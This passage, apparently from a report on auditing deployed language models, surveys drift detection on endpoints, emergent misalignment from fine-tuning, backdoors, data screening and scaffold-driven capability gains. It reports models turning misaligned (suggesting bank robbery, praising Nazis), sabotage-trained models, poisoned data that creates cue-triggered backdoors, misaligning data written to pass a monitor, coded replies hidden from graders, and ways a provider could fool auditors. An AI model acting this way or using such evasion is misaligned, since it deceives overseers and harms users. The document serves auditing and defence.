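Here p is the probability of one of the tokens, d is how far the change moves their scores apart, and τ is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at every temperature, and the ratio grows without limit as τ falls towards zero because τ² is in the denominator. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as τ falls, much faster than τ², so the ratio drops to zero.

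The next table applies the formula to a change that moves two scores apart by 0.01.

| Temperature | Favoured token's share after a tie breaks | SNR² for a tie | SNR² if one token leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 0.000025 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 0.25 | Practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 25 | Practically 0 |

At a temperature of 1, an auditor would need about 314,000 replies to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 50.25% from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At a temperature of 0.01, the auditor would need about 35 replies.

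Near-ties behave like ties because computers round the scores and the scores vary slightly between identical requests. Exact ties should almost never occur, since scores can take any value. To find prompts that produce near-ties, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different answers. The auditor then records 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later sends each prompt three more times to check for a change.

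Three replies to one prompt are too few to show whether its tie has broken. If the two answers are still equally likely, all three replies will match a quarter of the time, which looks the same as a broken tie. All five prompts would do this together only about once in 1,000 checks, so the auditor averages the results over the prompts.

On an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only replies reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

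The researchers then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With up to 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%, and including models that always reason before they answer raised it to 78%. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token. In a separate search, they found border inputs on Anthropic's endpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none on Amazon's endpoint for the same model after nearly 15,000 requests.

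Border inputs for one model rarely work on another, so the auditor has to search for new ones for each endpoint and after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint. It converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measures how much these lists change over time.

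### How often endpoints change

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints at ten providers, sending requests every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year.

Every hour, the researchers compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They raised an alarm only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. Such a strict rule made sense because the study involved about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms if no endpoint had changed.

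Under this rule, the method also loses most of the sensitivity it showed on TinyChange. A difference of 1.0 in log probability means a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. Smaller changes would not have counted, and neither would a large change that a provider introduced gradually, because the baseline kept moving. The researchers suggest trying a CUSUM. An auditor could set its limit to give a chosen average run length, which the 12-standard-deviation rule does not provide.

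Nobody knows how many of the 37 alarms were correct. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier alarms in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One of the later alarms probably came from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text, because the probabilities had stayed the same.

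All but three of the alarms concerned open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the original. The study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but it watched them for only 6.9 endpoint-years in total, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

The border-input researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found persistent changes on eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is almost three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the second study favoured cheap endpoints and used a different rule for counting changes. Under that rule, the replies had to stay on one side of a limit for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four more, so a change was already several days old when it was confirmed.

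Together AI recorded one of the eight changes in its public changelog, which independently confirms it. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Customers who had not read the changelog would have kept using the old name. Two other changes, on endpoints that served a DeepSeek model, may have been similar swaps, since Together had announced a swap for that model a few days earlier.

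A provider could make this monitoring unnecessary by labelling each configuration reliably. OpenAI's endpoint returns a code, the "system fingerprint", that is meant to identify the configuration behind each reply. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names over two months. The code was not stable enough to identify a configuration for any of the six, including the dated versions that customers use to avoid changes. An auditor who treated every new code as a new model would raise far too many alarms. The codes also don't show how large a change was or which component it affected.

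### A change is not a rise in risk

Log-probability tracking and border inputs react to any lasting change in the output, whatever its cause. New driver software for the server's chips or a new batch of chips can trigger them without making the model more dangerous. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish such causes because they aim to protect customers who need stable results, for whom any undisclosed change is a problem.

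The methods can also miss a rise in risk, since a new tool, a better scaffold or a surge in users doesn't change how the endpoint answers "x". If a provider switched off a filter that blocks questions about explosives, the methods would miss that too, because a single letter wouldn't have triggered the filter.

Auditors may also blame the wrong company. Many customers reach models through gateways, which pass requests on to a provider, and *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) found faults in this layer. One gateway switched to a different provider after an error and still reported success. An auditor could mistake that switch for a change of model. Another program turned off the safety filters on Google's Gemini without recording it. That is a real loss of protection, and Google's own tests of its model would not reveal it. By 15 October 2026, maintainers had fixed seven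 of the 26 problems that the researchers reported publicly.

A provider that wants to avoid detection could also recognise the monitoring requests and keep answering them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler method, in which the provider trains the new version to match the old one on the questions an auditor is likely to ask. The auditor could then send any number of such questions without detecting the change. Nobody has shown that a provider has done this. Auditors can also lose access for ordinary reasons. On 24 September 2025, within a single hour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens, which made one-token monitoring there impossible.

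#### A cheap alarm for an expensive test

Even so, a cheap detector is useful for deciding when to run a proper safety test, and Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking for this purpose. To estimate roughly how much it could save, suppose an auditor watches 200 endpoints for a doubling of the rate of bad replies from 1% to 2%. As in a staged rollout, each comparison needs about 2,300 graded replies from each version, and grading each set of 2,300 costs about $3.60 at the price Li gives.

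Testing all 200 endpoints every day would cost about $262,000 a year. At 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, testing only after an alarm would take 172 tests and cost about $620, plus $720 for the first set of baselines. These figures exclude the price of the replies, which would fall in the same proportion.

The auditor has to collect the baseline in advance, because the old version may no longer be available once the detector flags a change. Some tests are also worth running on a fixed schedule, since the detector can't pick up a loosened filter or a new jailbreak. Kirgis and colleagues reported in 2026 that ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months under the same model name. A single-letter prompt might have revealed a change, but only a test with long conversations could show what the change was.

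Businesses that use a model can add a similar check to their own software. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "compatibility gates", which run a customer's safety and performance tests on an update and block it until a person has reviewed any failure. A gate can hold back an update only while the provider still offers the old version. If the provider changes the model without notice, the gate can only take the product offline or switch to another model.

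### Separating harmless changes from harmful ones

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to reduce the alarms caused by harmless technical changes, such as a new temperature setting. The auditor collects 200 replies and uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model was to write each one. A temperature change makes replies more or less likely overall, which the auditor can correct for. A substitute model also writes some replies that would be unlikely from the advertised model at any temperature.

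This makes it possible to catch a provider that sends only a tenth of its requests to another model. The test detected such partial swaps at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and each audit cost less than $0.16 in provider charges. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. That is acceptable for a single audit but high for regular monitoring, because an unchanged endpoint with a 6.9% false-alarm rate would fail about one audit in 14 or 15.

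*KBF* (2026) addresses the same problem for resellers of closed models, where no local copy exists. It sends the official endpoint questions from the edge of the model's knowledge and keeps those that get a stable answer, preferring ones that a cheaper model answers differently. A reseller serving the same model should give the same answers. Both methods can ignore a harmless change in how a provider runs a model, but a swap they detect is not necessarily dangerous, since the substitute could be safer.

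To find out whether a change matters for safety, an auditor has to look at how the model responds to risky requests. *RADE* (2026) suggests sorting each reply into a type, such as an answer or a refusal, and calculating the share of requests whose reply type differs between two versions. If 40 requests in 1,000 change from refusal to answer and another 40 change the other way, the refusal rate stays the same but this share is 8%. *RADE* stresses that such a result is not in itself a failure and only identifies requests to inspect. The measure misses changes in the content of an answer, for example from vague advice on making a weapon to precise instructions.

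An auditor can conclude little from an 8% difference in answers without knowing how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues measured this in 2023 for opinion questions. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, but when they asked the same version twice, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in March and 7.0% in June.

#### A calibrated test for harmful drift

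*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure harmful change from outside. Kaplan treats a safety test like a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading twice for the same object and respond correctly to known weights. The method first compares two samples from one unchanged model and checks that the difference is about zero. To test the response to known changes, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful.

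The questions tested whether the model seeks resources or powers beyond its task, accepts being stopped or modified, and refuses clearly harmful requests. An AI grader rated the replies. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Training on harmful advice produced a far larger shift than training on correct advice, so in this setting an outsider could distinguish harmful from harmless retraining by the model's behaviour alone. A single overall score would not have shown the difference, because the change was concentrated in self-interest and compliance with harmful requests.

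Kaplan also found that such a test can fail when a model reasons before it answers, as Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models tested, can. With reasoning switched on, its replies looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. The shift appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew, and measurements of the model's internal activity showed the same steady movement. The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers and showed no hidden bad intentions. Reasoning seems to have overridden the tendencies learned from the harmful advice.

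An auditor who tests only the default setting could pass a model whose answers become harmful when a customer turns reasoning off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off, where the endpoint allows it.

The experiment used two small models and deliberate retraining, and nobody has yet applied the method to a provider's silent update. The method's questions are also easy to recognise as a test. The most test-like questions showed as much drift as the others, but Kaplan could not rule out that a model behaves better because it recognises them.

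## Fine-tuning by customers and downloaders

An outside auditor usually wants to know whether one model has changed, but fine-tuning can produce many variants of that model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all let customers upload a file of example conversations to train a private variant, which a company then hosts for them. A provider with 5,000 such customers may be serving 5,000 variants, none identical to the model it tested before release. When a company publishes a model's weights, as Meta does with Llama, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a copy without the company knowing.

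The provider can easily date a change to a hosted variant because it runs the training job. It is harder to find the few jobs, among thousands, that made a model more dangerous. Some customers remove the safeguards deliberately, while others do it by accident, using data whose effects are hard to predict from reading it.

### Insecure code and its side effects

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model wrote insecure code, as expected. But in conversations unrelated to programming, it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 follow-up. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task emergent misalignment.

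One control used insecure code presented as educational. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) notes that this data did not make the model broadly misaligned, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause the effect.

Outside researchers discovered the problem by questioning the finished model. About four months later, OpenAI's own researchers confirmed it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They repeated the code experiment and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. The fine-tuned models then answered 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. An automated grader counted an answer as misaligned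 only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers produced misalignment in every subject, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by reading the training files.

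The rate of misaligned answers varies widely between models and datasets. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues used three new datasets to train small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with earlier figures of 6% and 69%. They saw the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, even in a model with only half a billion weights. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The results differ partly because Turner and colleagues were looking for data that produces the effect reliably. Size also seems to matter, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found stronger misalignment in larger models, and *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* found, across 24 models, that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more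 readily from a small share of bad data.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

Wang and colleagues' experiments count against two simple explanations. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, which suggests that fine-tuning did not cause the misalignment merely by undoing safety training. The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when it was trained by reinforcement learning, with only a score that rewarded wrong answers. Because o3-mini wrote its own answers, this result counts against the explanation that GPT-4o copied traces of bad intent from the wording of its training answers, which another model had written.

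Some researchers think that fine-tuning a model on bad answers can change its other behaviour because the model has learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains. On this account, the fine-tuning strengthens whichever character would give such answers, along with that character's other habits.

To test this, the researchers split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for ones that became more active after fine-tuning. The most influential one responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they don't explain why training strengthens a general character instead of teaching only the narrow task.

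*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task it is fine-tuned on, but that misbehaving more broadly is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts surveyed before the original emergent misalignment result was known had failed to predict it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that, among models trained on false facts, those that still treated the true fact as true afterwards became more misaligned. The same false fact did less harm when the training data described a world in which it was true.

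These explanations could all be partly right. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the cause still open. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that the effect is brittle and depends on seemingly minor properties of the data. Its experiments produced misalignment, and a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but much of that recovery came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could push the models in and out of misalignment repeatedly.

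That makes quick repairs look less reliable. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, but did not report a check for answer length. A provider that repairs a variant this way should test it again after any further fine-tuning.

### Lost refusals after harmless fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can also become more dangerous without giving malicious answers, by refusing less often. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that even common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful data did. Someone who wanted to remove the refusals needed only ten examples.

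Later work has found the same problem in newer models. Egler and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model on harmless text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and the fine-tuned model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Its answers weren't especially helpful or coherent, so counting missed refusals would overstate the practical danger. Wang and colleagues saw GPT-4o become mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 training steps on ordinary human-written data.

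Some of these signals are false alarms. The usual test for emergent misalignment flagged versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that had been fine-tuned on several harmless real-world datasets. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* concludes from a reading of the flagged answers that the test overestimates the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing the grader or the threshold substantially changes the measured rate for the same answers. The test can also flag a general loss of ability as misalignment. A provider therefore needs a baseline from harmless fine-tuning jobs, because comparing only with the original model will raise alarms about ordinary side effects.

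### Reading the training file

Providers already run automated filters on customers' training files, and these can work well on overtly harmful material. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the WildGuard filter labelled all the bad-advice examples harmful. Filters that judge examples one at a time work less well when each example looks innocent.

Egler and colleagues tested detection on eight harmful fine-tuning jobs whose files had passed content moderation. They gave an AI agent access to each file and asked it to rate the job's risk from 0 to 10. With the threshold set to flag 1% of audits of harmless jobs, the agent flagged 23.1% of audits of harmful jobs from the file alone.

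*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could predict which faults fine-tuning would increase in a model, before any training. The benchmark combines 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of fault, such as deception and flattery. A fault counts only if it rises by more than the usual drift from harmless fine-tuning. Leading models did little better than guessing when simply asked for a prediction. The best method combined an AI's reading of the dataset with the original model's tendencies and how common each fault is overall. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, it was right 69.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

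That accuracy would be too low for automatic blocking. Suppose one file in 100 is harmful, and the method correctly classifies about 70% of harmful files and 70% of harmless ones. It would raise about 42 false alarms for every harmful file it caught. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harmful files.

The method may be more useful for choosing which examples to remove. It found problematic examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Removing the flagged examples from UltraChat, a real set of training conversations, usually improved results on a multiple-choice test of misalignment, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

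#### Data that passes and still does harm

Two studies from autumn 2026 show more serious limits to screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts. The experiment shows that misaligning data can get past such a monitor, but not how often a real customer would manage it, because the setup deliberately favoured the attacker and such monitors are only one of several defences.

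The other study, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), found that poisoned data that is nearly harmless alone can create a backdoor when mixed with clean data. A backdoor is bad behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. In one experiment on Qwen3-8B, another small open model, 6.7% of answers given with the cue were misaligned after training on the poisoned data alone, compared with 15.7% after training on the mixture. Without the cue, misalignment after training on the mixture stayed close to its original level.

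A provider that tests each part of a customer's data separately could therefore approve all of it and still produce a harmful variant. Clarke and colleagues tested only small language models and a simple image classifier. They built the poisoned data themselves, so it is unknown how often such combinations occur in real customers' files.

*Knowingly Wrong* saw no difference in harmful content between two datasets that taught the same false facts, yet training on one made the model more misaligned. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that one model can pass traits to another through data with no obvious connection to those traits. It concluded that filtering the data may be insufficient to prevent this, even in principle.

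### Watching the training run

Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps, and a provider can save and test the model along the way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models learned their intended task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of task performance. For closed models, whose customers can't test intermediate versions, training in smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. These figures measure prevention, not how many harmless jobs a provider would stop if it acted on intermediate test results.

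A provider can also measure the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of right and wrong answers and tracked an internal feature linked to questionable characters. The feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of wrong answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

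The feature's activity separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error among the models examined. It would probably do less well on other models, because the researchers had chosen the feature by studying many of the same models they tested it on. It is also unclear how a provider should treat the rise at 5%, which could be an early warning or, if the variant never misbehaves, a false alarm. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions will later get misaligned answers. Because misalignment varies between questions, this could help a provider choose which ones to test.

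### Testing the finished variant

The simplest check on a finished variant is to ask it a fixed set of harmful questions. Egler and colleagues used 330 questions on subjects such as malware and physical harm. They then gave the auditing agent different combinations of tools, including a version of this test tailored with clues from the training file. For example, if the file suggests that a phrase switches off refusals, the agent can add that phrase to each question.

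| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs caught with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File, free questioning and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, free questioning and tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including file summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

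The standard test caught fewer than one harmful job in five at the 1% setting because several variants misbehaved only when someone used the right cue or code. One variant gave harmful answers to 4% of the standard questions, but to 57% when the agent added a cue from the file. An ordinary test would miss Clarke and colleagues' backdoors for the same reason.

The percentages are imprecise because each row rests on only 160 audits of eight harmful variants and 100 audits of five harmless ones. A 1% false-alarm rate is therefore a single false alarm, and one unusually high score for a harmless variant can change a whole row. This helps explain why the agent with all the tools caught only 6.2% when no false alarms were allowed. Pooling ten audits made the results steadier and, for the agent with only the file and free questioning, raised the detection rate without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

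Even a 1% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when harmful jobs are rare. If 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful, the agent with all the tools would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 others, so only about one alarm in 19 would be correct. Some of the wrong alarms would still be useful. The agent sometimes flagged "harmless" variants because their refusals had weakened, as with the Kashmiri model. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on whether the provider is looking for malicious customers or dangerous models.

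A human-led audit can outperform an automated one, but it costs more. In an Anthropic experiment, a human-led audit distinguished three models trained to sabotage their work from two harmless ones, while an automated agent working alone found only one of the three. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the sabotage was overt.

#### Why the data is not enough

Testing the fine-tuned model provides evidence that the training file cannot, because the same examples can have different effects depending on the original model, the number and size of the training steps, and the other data in the mixture. The fine-tuned model's behaviour reflects all of these together. Theories of emergent misalignment are still unsettled, but a provider doesn't need a correct one to test the model.

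A test can still miss problems its questions don't cover, and the file can suggest which questions to ask. When no false alarms were allowed, the standard test scored 1.9% and the tailored test 45.3%, which is the best evidence for using the file and the test together. The provider also has to test the exact version it will serve, after the last round of training.

### Monitoring the variant in use

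A provider that hosts a variant can keep checking its requests and replies. Egler and colleagues left this step to later work, so their detection rates don't include any detections it would add. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use detectors that need little compute and read a model's internal activity to catch attempts to bypass its safeguards. Fine-tuning changes that activity, so a provider may need to recalibrate the detectors for each variant.

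Little-used variants produce little evidence of a change in risk. In the earlier control-chart example, detecting a rise in bad replies from 1% to 2% took about 1,760 graded replies. If a provider watches 1,000 variants and wants no more than one false alarm in 1,000 days across all of them, each chart needs about twice as many replies to detect the same rise. A variant that produces 20 replies a day would take almost six months to produce that many.

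A severely misaligned variant might be much quicker to detect. If 15% of its ordinary replies were bad, a sample of about 50 replies would be enough. But the rates in the emergent misalignment studies come from questions chosen to provoke bad answers, and the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. A customer who has trained a variant to communicate in code can also hide harmful exchanges from a grader that can't read the code. Egler and colleagues' agent learned two such codes from the training files, so providers have another reason to keep those files after training ends.

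### Open weights

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the original developer can't inspect the training file or the training run used to fine-tune them, and has no usage logs. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old copies.

Some makers publish their variants on sites such as Hugging Face, a large public library of models. Anyone can download a published variant, test it and study its internal activity, which is more access than an outside auditor has to a closed model. The training data is often missing, though, so an auditor may not know which cues to try. A dangerous variant on such a site also doesn't prove bad intent. Turner and colleagues, for example, published their misaligned models there so that other researchers could study them.

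Download counts roughly indicate interest in a variant. They don't measure how many people use it or for what, because one download may serve a whole company and an automated program may download the same file many times. Private variants don't appear in the counts. Investigators can discover one after an incident, but only if they recover the model or find other evidence of which model the attacker used.

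Someone can privately fine-tune an open model on a closed model's answers without alerting the closed model's provider. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes research in which fine-tuning open models on harmless answers from leading closed models narrowed the gap in harmful capabilities by up to 71%. The provider would see only acceptable requests and replies in its logs, and neither developer could monitor the computer where the open model became more capable.

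## More capability from the same weights: tools, scaffolds and computing time

People can make a model more capable without changing its weights by connecting it to new tools, writing a better scaffold, giving it more attempts or paying for more computing time. Anyone with access to the model through an endpoint can do most of this. Comparing weights can't detect these gains, because the weights stay the same. Measuring the gains requires testing the model again under the new conditions. Researchers who did so in 2025 and 2026 found anything from no gain to a sixfold increase in the length of task a model could complete.

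### How small improvements add up on long tasks

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to break into a practice network and gets each step right 95% of the time. If any uncorrected mistake ends the attempt, the agent succeeds 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). A better scaffold that checks each step and corrects half the mistakes would raise the success rate to 97.5% for each step and 60% for the whole attempt. On a task with 100 steps, the same scaffold would raise success from 0.6% to 8%.

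New tools can have the same effect by letting a program reliably do a step that the model does badly. They can also let the model do things it couldn't do before, such as run code or search the web. More computing time lets the agent abandon a failed approach and try another before its budget runs out. Evaluators usually measure that budget in tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes.

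A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it may lose access to its early findings during a long task. A scaffold can give it a form of memory by replacing older text with a summary, or by saving notes for the agent to read in its next session. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that harmful information stored this way is easy to remove by deleting the document. But if an attacker runs the scaffold, only the attacker can delete the document.

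A scaffold can also run several copies of a model, or several different models, in separate roles. One may plan, another act and a third check the result, which can catch errors that the second missed.

Repeated attempts need no new software. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. To benefit, an attacker must be able to recognise a success and start again after a failure. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, note that hackers can usually tell when they have broken in, but can't always start again. They can attack a program on their own computer any number of times, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures.

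### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to put such improvements on a single scale. It uses the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing used in training to get the same improvement. If a model with a new scaffold performs as well as a model from the same family trained with five times the computing, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

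The researchers searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases in which a smaller model with some technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training computing gives a lower limit for the gain. On one programming test, for example, GPT-3.5 in an agent scaffold outperformed GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much computing to train, so the scaffold was worth more than a tenfold increase in training computing, although it made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce.

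Most of the estimates were above 5 and some were above 20, but they varied greatly between tasks. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave an estimated factor of about 2 on some tests and more than 26 on another. A set of tools that included a translator did not significantly improve translation. The highest estimates, such as more than 3,900 for teaching a model to follow instructions, don't apply here because they came from fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

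Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers tend to publish results on the tests where their technique looks best, and a high figure may mean only that extra training barely helps on that test. One extrapolation gave a gain of 1,200,000, which they considered implausible. The measure also stops making sense when a bare model can't do the task at all, as with most agent tasks. More recent studies therefore compare success rates directly.

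### The same model with a larger budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done much of this work on hacking. Its exercises ask an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system. Evaluators used to cap each attempt at a few million tokens or less, because older agents lost track of long tasks and gained little from a larger budget. Models released in November 2025 gained more. About four months later, AISI and the security company Irregular published a joint study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. In that study, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

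AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with the same weights, one recent model's horizon at 80% reliability was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million.

AISI can make this comparison with one set of runs by letting the agent work up to the high limit, recording when it solves each task, and counting every task still unsolved at 2.5 million tokens as a failure at that budget. This saves money, but an agent told it has only 2.5 million tokens might work differently, for instance by submitting a hasty answer near the end.

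A small token budget understates a model's capability most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a human would take, so an agent with a fixed budget is most likely to run out on the longest tasks. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated corporate networks, and no model AISI tested succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Even 50 million tokens may be far fewer than a model can use. On MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to a billion.

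Some reported jumps in capability come from new weights, although they can look like the effect of better elicitation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. AISI was testing a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model), so the result does not show how much a larger budget or better scaffold would have improved the earlier checkpoint.

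#### Where extra computing helps

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on tasks beyond hacking. It gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold and far more tokens than usual, and ran each task ten times. The table compares the six models' average scores at the largest token budget in common use with their average scores at the new limit.

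| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Mean gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work in a computer terminal | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
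| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI found that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Medical scores, by contrast, had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that computing time helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The mathematics figure is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

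In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and could keep submitting answers until it succeeded. With that feedback, the larger budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points, compared with 8.3 without it. A hacker gets similar feedback without extra effort, but in many other fields people can't quickly tell whether an answer is right. Even the runs without feedback were scored generously, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of the benchmarks.

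### The same model in a different scaffold

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, describes a test in which the model rewrites code to run faster. The model's best speedup was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about eight hours for a 200-fold speedup and about 40 for a 300-fold one, so the experimental scaffold raised the model's best result from roughly a day of expert work to more than a week. Both speedups are best results, not averages, so chance may account for part of the gap.

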